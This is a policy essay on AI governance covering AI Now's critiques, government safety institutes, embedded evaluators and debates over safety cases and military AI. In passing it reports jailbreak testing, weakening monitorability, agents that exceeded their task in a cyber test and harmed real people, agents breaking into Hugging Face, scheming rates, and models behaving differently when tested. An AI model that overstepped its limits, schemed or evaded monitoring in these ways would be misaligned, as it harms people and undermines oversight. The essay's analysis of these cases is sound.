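The British and American governments later moved away from both existential risk and present harms. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Rachovitsa, the institute also removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public materials. American officials told scientists working with their own institute to drop "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" along with "AI safety". Rachovitsa attributes the British change to the new priorities in Washington, so we can't infer from these events what a broader Bletchley agenda would have achieved, but they do show that governments can stop talking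 about extinction without becoming more interested in discrimination.

### The United Nations and New Delhi

AI Now was more supportive of the United Nations. On September 25, 2025, Kak (2025) spoke in New York at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She backed its plan for an independent scientific panel because companies under pressure to profit have "every incentive" to exaggerate benefits and play down risks. She also asked for redistributive taxes, public funding for alternative kinds of AI, and coordinated action to stop the companies that control key resources from shutting out everyone else. She cautioned only that countries seeking AI "sovereignty" might end up just subsidizing their own big firms.

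Deshmukh and colleagues complained that the chief executives who turn the AI summits into media events ignore other international forums.

By the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI Now was asking, "Should we even engage?" Deshmukh and colleagues thought campaigners had more influence in national politics and in local fights over data centers. They liked the Indian government's talk of "democratization" but suspected it would come to mean more customers for American AI. They cited India's digital payments system as a warning. The government promoted it as open public infrastructure, but Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate it.

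AI Now went anyway, and on the last day it co-hosted a panel with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, which Kak moderated. Ravneet Kaur, who chairs India's competition regulator, described its study of the AI market, including the risks of exclusive deals and of customers getting locked in to one supplier. Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026) also reports that Alondra Nelson, a former Biden official, praised the summit for letting in students, "aunties" and other members of the public. The summit came closer than any other to the one Kak had hoped for in 2023, though AI Now had to help organize the panel. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) was harsher about the event as a whole, arguing that the gap between the protection of rights and the industry's power had grown with every summit.

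### The Manchester Compact

Loss of control returned to the top of the agenda in late 2026. On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

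- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AI Now has asked for some of this since 2023, particularly the independent checks. Burnham also shares its view of who should be in charge. He had said in September that governments rather than tech companies should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). But none of the guardrails deals with competition, discrimination or working conditions.

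Governments may find it hard to agree on even this much. In September 2026 all the G20's members backed an American-led approach that relies on existing regulators rather than new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). AI Now also wants governments to use existing laws, but the communiqué it signed at Bletchley asked for new powers as well.

Two days before announcing his plan, Burnham spoke to the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind, and he intended to call the head of OpenAI next. His office mentioned no such conversations with unions or civil rights groups.

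## Can government AI safety institutes hold companies to account?

Burnham wants independent experts to check how AI developers manage risk. Governments already do some of this checking through the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes can test a company's newest models before release, but only with the company's consent, and neither can stop a release.

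### How a government test works

Before an institute can test a model, the company has to give it access. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute early access to their most advanced models, according to *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that studies how AI affects society. At that time, testers could usually send prompts to a model and read its replies, but they couldn't inspect its training data.

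Access has improved since then. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American institute, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that American testers often get models with their safeguards weakened or removed. This lets them see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

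The testers then look for dangerous abilities and weak defenses. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), British tests cover subjects including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people. To test safeguards, the institute's staff play the attacker and time how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules.

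Company staff and government officials learn far more about evaluation results than the public does. OpenAI said it included outside findings in the documents it publishes with new models "where possible and relevant". By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but NIST reported none of the findings in its announcement.

If a test goes badly, the company decides what to do about it. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements".

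### What powers do the institutes have?

The British institute is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the British institute can't attach conditions, such as further tests, to a model's release. Its access to models also depended on developers' goodwill, and in May 2024 press reports suggested that three of the four main developers had failed to hand over their latest models before release.

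Britain still has no AI law that would change this, and the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, doesn't seem to be asking for one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes instead to work with the companies on good practice that might later inform formal standards.

The American institute also relies on agreements with companies. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and tests before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements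 in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities. One purpose of the new agreements has little to do with holding companies to account: helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

A testing body can be independent of the companies and still have very little independence from politicians. As Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the president wanted agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", and by October CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration was also planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's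 officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

The European Union's AI Office enforces a law, the EU AI Act. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison from a European think tank, found that the office was the only member of the international network of institutes with regulatory powers. But more than 100 days after its launch, it had no chief scientist or head of AI safety. The British institute had hired much faster. CFG suggested that the AI Office might do better to focus on enforcement and leave the science to a separate body.

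There is a reasonable defense of institutes without powers. Companies may be more open with scientists who can't punish them, and a government can learn a lot about AI before it decides what to require. But the defense only works if another body can act on what the scientists find, and Britain has no such body for frontier models.

### Kak's questions about independence

AI Now never rejected government testing. Kak welcomed it at Bletchley, but she thought the companies' agreement would remain "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into regulation. Her doubts about the testers' independence came down to whether they had:

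- the right incentives to be independent
- enough resources
- the access and transparency they needed
- legal protection

She also asked about systems already in public use and demanded "real enforceable consequences" for any harms that evaluators uncovered. In her view, companies shouldn't release a system widely until they have shown that they dealt with its risks and complied with existing law. This would reverse the present arrangement, in which companies decide for themselves whether to release a model.

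The British institute is fairly well funded. CFG reported that it had started with more than £100 million and a promise of steady funding until 2030, while its American counterpart had $10 million for 2024–25. Still, the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year.

Incentives are a bigger problem. The institutes need good relations with AI companies to get access to their models, as Iyer (2024) explained in *From Safety to Innovation*, an overview for Tech Policy Press. Critics therefore worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Some AI companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. That reflects well on its staff, but it also means that the companies could choose which institute examined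 their models.

### From "safety" to "security"

The British institute changed its name on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the official reasons in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle kept the concern about losing control of AI, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

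Heidy Khlaaf, responding for AI Now, saw the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of frontier AI, just as the big AI companies were. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the hint that the institute might investigate the dangers of these uses. She argued that frontier models have security holes of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She feared that such systems would be cleared after only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny", before they were ready.

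Khlaaf wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle was offering nearly the opposite, and told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. I think Kyle has the stronger argument under the present rules, because an institute that kept its distance from the companies would have nothing to test. But that is a reason to change the rules so that governments can compel companies to hand over their models, which would make Khlaaf's demand practical.

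Her statement didn't mention bias, which was what bothered many other critics. Kyle said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also claimed that the new name reflected the priorities its team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with Rishi Sunak's promise at its launch in 2023 that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* cited that promise and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who said it was unclear whether anyone in government still planned to deal with these harms.

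Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, through a program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to tackle discrimination by AI. Specialists in biological weapons may well be the wrong people to judge whether a hiring tool is fair, but supporting new methods doesn't ensure that anyone checks the tools employers already use.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed

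In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had already proposed a more detailed alternative, in which the British institute would work with sector regulators and test AI products where people use them. AI Now also holds that testing what a model can do doesn't show that it is safe in a given use. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that a company might alter a model after the test, and even small changes can override its safety features, so the test may reveal little about the product people end up using.

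Its main proposal was to give officials new legal powers. They could compel companies to provide their models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information about labor practices. They could also block a dangerous release or take an unsafe product off the market. Fees on industry might help pay for this, as they do in pharmaceuticals and finance.

The proposal centres on a comparison with medicine, where drug companies help regulators design clinical trials but the regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that testing without such a power was close to meaningless. That goes too far, because a warning can be useful even when nobody has to obey it, but Kak's "enforceable consequences" would require a power of this kind. In August 2025 the group set out five tests for a planned British AI bill, including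 who decides what "safe AI" means and what powers of intervention regulators would have, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

### What the institutes have found

The best reply to these criticisms is the British institute's published research. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

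The government says the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, so its tests may deserve some credit for the improvement. But the companies also had their own reasons to improve, and the figure doesn't show how much of the change came from the tests. Cases in which a government test delayed or stopped a release are much harder to find. NIST mentioned product improvements without giving an example.

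On December 2, 2026, the British institute published a more worrying result. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They tracked these properties in tests of models before release, which outsiders without special access couldn't have done. A captured institute would not be eager to publish this finding, since it reflects badly on the whole industry.

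The institute has also been open about its own mistakes. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task during one of its cyber tests and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

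The institutes can find things out and, at least in Britain, tell the public. This holds companies to account, but only through embarrassment and persuasion. The British government said the trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some safety researchers also object that testing a model just before release comes too late. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive people, made this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures. Apollo argued that a pre-release test couldn't have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies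 with the same access as employees.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but it can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

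OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organizations:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
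- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge, though he was glad OpenAI had chosen credible partners "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

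That remark also answers Kak's question about legal protection. The evaluators' rights come from agreements with the companies they evaluate, and no law required either company to make one. Both arrangements give evaluators clearly better access than the 2024 tests did, and Anthropic's is the stronger of the two in this respect.

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies vary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thought its project looked a lot like contract work, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than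 $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

The rules on publication matter most for public accountability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could stop Apollo from quoting an employee who contradicts the company, whose account an evaluator would most want to include. Apollo does have the right to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how redactions limit its conclusions, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights.

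METR has used a similar safeguard. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't also have to trust the companies.

METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what outside evaluators can add. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic was less certain, calling it "plausible" that the speedup exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private report, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without METR, the public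 would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring version. In comments to The Intercept that the AI Now Institute lists on its website, Khlaaf had warned in September that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest.

But Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, and on November 27 the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, asked why. A week later, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic wouldn't give it to the committee either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024 would have let a regulator demand the documents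 and check them in private, so that Anthropic's rivals didn't see them.

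## Has the AI field changed what "safety" means?

Anthropic's dispute with the Commons committee was about who may see the evidence behind a risk report. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now have a more basic complaint, that AI companies and many safety researchers no longer use the word "safety" as engineers do. Their April 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, calls this change "safety revisionism" and argues that it has lowered the standard AI must meet before an army uses it.

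The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but not its process. When engineers build a reactor, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the engineers then have to show that their design stays within that limit. The institute says that AI companies skipped the first step and replaced the second with looser tests, and that military buyers who recognize the vocabulary assume someone has set a limit and shown that the system meets it.

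### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the use of probabilities to analyze risk. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or a person will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act and below which the risk is allowed. A country's risk tolerance might be that it accepts nuclear power as long as it adds almost nothing to the dangers of ordinary life. Engineers can design a plant to meet a threshold, such as a rule that it may not cause the death of more than one in a million nearby residents each year.

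Officials also have to choose whose risk to count. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of death, while societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills all 1,000 people living nearby. Each neighbor's individual risk is one in a million. A thousand household machines, each with the same yearly chance of killing its one owner, would produce the same individual risk and the same average of 0.001 deaths a year, but they would be very unlikely to kill all 1,000 owners at once.

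Starr also used the distinction to describe how a society weighs suffering. On an individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. According to Khlaaf and West, he thought autocracies and armies relied too heavily on the societal scale because they cared most about preserving the regime, while democracies used a mixture of both scales. Khlaaf and West see the American push for military AI as a drift toward the scale autocracies favor.

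That inference is weak, because democracies also give extra weight to large disasters. In 1980, expert advisers to the American nuclear regulator proposed counting one accident that killed many people as worse than many accidents that killed one or two each. Human extinction is the extreme case of societal risk, and people can worry about it without favoring autocracy.

Starr's view of experts matters more to the argument. As Khlaaf and West report it, he held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. An engineer can estimate that a power plant design will kill one person in a million each year, but can't measure whether the electricity is worth those deaths. That depends on what people value and on who bears the danger, often without having chosen it.

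The record of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly supports this division of labor, though the history was messier than they suggest. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the country's standard type of reactor until 1975. Before then, engineers relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection, and officials never directly answered "how safe is safe enough?"

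The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's expert advisers to ask for numerical safety goals, and they drafted the first set in 1980. The commission then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, invited public comment, and adopted goals for a two-year trial in 1983. A plant was not to add more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of sudden death from other accidents or to the surrounding population's risk of fatal cancer. The commission adopted the final policy in 1986.

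In the nuclear case, technologists proposed the limits as well as supplying the estimates. Starr, who by then worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, also proposed limits. He wanted safety goals that relied heavily on the industry's financial self-interest, because a wrecked reactor costs its owner a fortune. He accepted that the regulator had to check the owners' work and require measures that protect the public but not the plant. Even so, his views support the case against self-regulation less than Khlaaf and West suggest. The nuclear case differs from AI because a public body heard the proposals and made the final decision, whereas the companies that build frontier AI propose their own limits and then decide whether they have met them.

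Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide the equivalent limits for AI. They admit this could take years or decades; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took seven years to set its own.

One of the figures they quote from Starr is wrong, though the mistake isn't theirs. Their footnote gives his upper limit as 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which is correct. It gives his design target as 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The abstract of Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981) has the same mismatch, and the NRC repeats it. One of the two target figures must be off by a factor of ten, but this doesn't affect the argument about who should choose the limit.

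### The tools engineers use

The main tool Khlaaf and West want to protect is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer writes the case, and in many industries a regulator must accept it before the system can operate.

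A safety case rests on hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and trace the causes. One method, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Another, failure modes and effects analysis, starts from each part and traces what happens if it breaks. The engineers then remove the hazards they can and reduce the others until further effort would be far out of proportion to the benefit.

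The two forms of testing are verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job where people will use it. Both depend on knowing what the job is. Khlaaf and West give the example of aviation, where officials certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, rather than certifying "vehicles" in general.

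For some protective systems, engineers also set a Safety Integrity Level, which states how often the protection may fail when something calls on it. These are the four levels, with the strictest at the top:

| Safety Integrity Level | Chance of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
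| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

In a hypothetical chemical tank, the pressure rises dangerously once a year, and a relief valve has to open each time. If society will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the valve can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time. That puts it in Level 3, with a risk reduction factor of 5,000.

To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the valve fails less than 0.02% of the time, the manufacturer needs about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. A valve that fails 0.02% of the time has a 0.9998ⁿ chance of working n times in a row, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 15,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 23,700 trials. The trials also have to resemble the conditions the valve will face in service.

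AI safeguards do badly by this measure. Britain's AI Security Institute got around the safeguards of every system it examined, so safeguards would probably not reach even Level 1 against an expert with a few hours to try. A company can easily run 15,000 test prompts, but they don't count as independent trials if one team wrote them all, because they share that team's blind spots.

### What the paper accuses AI companies of

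Khlaaf and West use "safety" to mean preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets, even when the system does what its makers intended. They think AI researchers have confused this with "alignment", which means getting a model to pursue its makers' goals, and with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. A targeting program, for example, can pursue its commander's goals and still pick the wrong house because its map is out of date.

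Their most detailed complaint concerns Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. As they read it, DeepMind sets targets for the robustness of its safeguards "based on a safety case". They say this is backwards, because developers should derive the target from a risk analysis and then use the safety case to argue that the system meets it. They also object that DeepMind treats a safety case as a way to mitigate risk, when it should contain the analysis of which mitigations the system needs.

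More charitably, DeepMind may have meant something similar to what engineers do when they work backward from an overall limit to the reliability each safeguard needs, as with the valve. But that calculation can't start without an overall limit. In a later version of the framework, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", again without giving a number.

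Khlaaf and West have a similar objection to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" or autonomously try to undermine its developer's safety measures. They say nobody has specified what "catastrophe", "undermine" and "autonomously" mean, or how likely these outcomes must be before a company has to act, so an engineer can't build a verifiable argument for such claims.

Khlaaf and West are right that company policies lack probabilities, but they go too far in saying that nobody has defined a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues point out that one of the works they criticize, a 2024 paper on AI safety cases by Joshua Clymer and others, defines it as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) at GovAI went further in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, six months before the AI Now paper appeared. They sketched a safety case in which a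 risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The figure was an illustration, and no public body had agreed to it, but it is the kind of threshold that Khlaaf and West say is missing.

"Red-teaming" has changed its meaning too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organization to test whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, as in the White House commitments, the term usually means attacking a model to find faults that the developer can fix. Khlaaf and West think the nearest engineering equivalent is stress testing, where engineers try unusual inputs to find unknown failures. But a stress test is designed for a particular use, and unless that use is defined, testers can't say which failures matter or how many are too many.

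They make the same objection to capability evaluations, the general tests of ability that the government institutes mostly run. A high score on general puzzles doesn't show that a model can translate intercepted phone calls accurately enough for an army to act on them. The paper names Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies that take this approach.

They think this matters most when armed forces buy AI. An officer responsible for managing risk hears that a model has a safety case and has passed red-teaming, assumes it meets the usual military standards, and approves it. They point to Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group meant to work out how to evaluate such models for military use. It chose capability evaluations over the established methods, and the department then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, meanwhile,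 advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security flaws.

The paper's examples from Gaza show what testing for a specific use might catch. The Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models are known to be poor at Arabic. The results could then feed into other targeting systems, compounding the errors. If three steps in a chain are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from cell tower data, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Testing the program in a real neighborhood should have exposed the undercount.

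Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on the average alone. But if a human analyst would otherwise pick the targets, an army needs to know whether the analyst's mistakes or the AI's would kill more civilians, and leaving human error out of the analysis makes that harder to learn.

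In July 2026, the AI Now Institute published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Khlaaf presented it on American television as evidence that armies in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran were relying on error-prone AI.

### How safety researchers answer

A general-purpose model has no single use, which makes it hard to write the kind of safety case AI Now wants. Buhl and colleagues reply that the "setting" can be broad. The safety case has to specify who can access the model, how, and with what safeguards, but not what each person will do with it. Their sketch describes a model open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI monitor that reports suspected misuse to staff.

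They then make an "inability argument" that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer consults experts to decide which abilities would be dangerous, then uses capability evaluations and outside red-teamers to show that the model lacks them. The developer also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

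In this scheme, capability evaluations and red-teaming become evidence within a safety case instead of a replacement for one. This works well for dangers that any user could bring about, such as help with a biological weapon. It doesn't work for an army choosing targets, because an argument that the model can't design a virus is not evidence of how well it understands Arabic. As Khlaaf and West say, an army would need a separate case for its own use.

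The lack of any record of failures is a harder problem. By the same arithmetic as for the valve, showing through experience alone that a system has a yearly chance of catastrophe below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million years of operation without one. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with meltdowns, so they estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. They add that engineers have long had reservations about Safety Integrity Levels even for simpler systems.

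A threshold can be useful before anyone can measure against it precisely. The nuclear advisers who asked for numerical goals in 1979 admitted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, according to the NRC. They still wanted the numbers as a yardstick for that judgment. If an AI company had to state the chance of catastrophe it considered acceptable, outsiders could at least dispute the figure.

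The best reply to AI Now is that statistics that work for worn-out parts give little reassurance about people who misuse a model or models that deceive their testers. An attacker deliberately looks for the one condition in which a model will fail. A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well for 15,000 trials and differently afterward.

Nuclear regulators had this problem too. The NRC explains that it left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low, but set no numerical target. So the precedent that Khlaaf and West admire most doesn't cover the kind of risk that worries many safety researchers most. Khlaaf and West answer that misuse of technology is nothing new and that claims about a model's autonomy are speculative. Misuse is indeed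 nothing new, but the NRC's experience suggests that familiarity doesn't make it any easier to quantify.

Feakins and colleagues take the more useful position that a safety case can handle deception without an exact probability. The group includes Habli, whose earlier work is among the sources Khlaaf and West rely on. In their worked example, they treat a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals like any other hazard and call for controls during development, at release and afterward. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. An engineer would recognize that as risk reduction, but the developer still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the true rate could be higher if the model recognized it was being tested.

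On the main charge, though, the York researchers largely agree with AI Now. They find that most work on frontier safety cases focuses on whether tests found a problem shortly before release, whereas a proper case would follow the system from its first design decisions until its retirement. Engineers don't call an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash during test flights. In one published AI example, researchers claimed that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack and attached test results, but gave no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where a document is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

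They would rather fix frontier safety cases than abandon them. They suggest that the capability levels in company frameworks could work somewhat like Safety Integrity Levels if industry standards supported them.

The methods AI Now defends also have weaknesses. Khlaaf and West call them "tried-and-true", but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Practitioners mostly think they do, while critics say they can create false confidence. The GovAI researchers also wanted developers to justify the thresholds in their frameworks, not just show that they had followed them, which is close to what AI Now asks for.

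The vocabulary, at least, is converging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute in July, has sections on defining a system's purpose and on checking whether it works as specified. A skeptic might call this more borrowing, and whether that is right will be clear only from the resulting safety cases.

### Did fear of extinction weaken military standards?

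Khlaaf and West also argue that technologists use speculative existential risks, along with a supposed arms race with China, as a pretext for discarding the old thresholds. To show this, they would need at least one example of an official accepting a weaker test because of worry about extinction or a misleading frontier safety framework, but they don't give one.

The same people often worry about both AI catastrophe and democracies losing their lead in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about the first and urged democracies to prevent the second, and his company has worked with Palantir to supply its models to American defense and intelligence agencies. A company that sells to the military while defining safety for itself has a conflict of interest, even if its concern about extinction is sincere.

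But the people who lowered the barriers gave other reasons. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would "win this race by becoming an AI-first warfighting force". His AI strategy of January 2026 called for contracts without the companies' own limits on use. Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, resisted. Armies also overestimated new technology long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Khlaaf and West themselves mention the "electronic battlefields" of Vietnam.

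They also suggest a subtler route. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". They think he could dismiss safety so easily because AI researchers had tied the word to hypothetical scenarios, when it used to mean that a power plant wouldn't fail. This is plausible, but one speech is weak evidence for it. It also fits poorly with the claim that borrowed safety language reassures military buyers, since a government that regards safety as hand-wringing has little need for reassurance.

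Many people who worry about catastrophe oppose the military use of unreliable AI. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed the industry's turn toward military work as an emerging harm. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation warned in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) that faster decisions leave commanders less time for judgment, especially if armies build AI into the command of nuclear weapons. The foundation added in *Artificial intelligence* that a system that performs well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably in the field, which is nearly the same as AI Now's argument.

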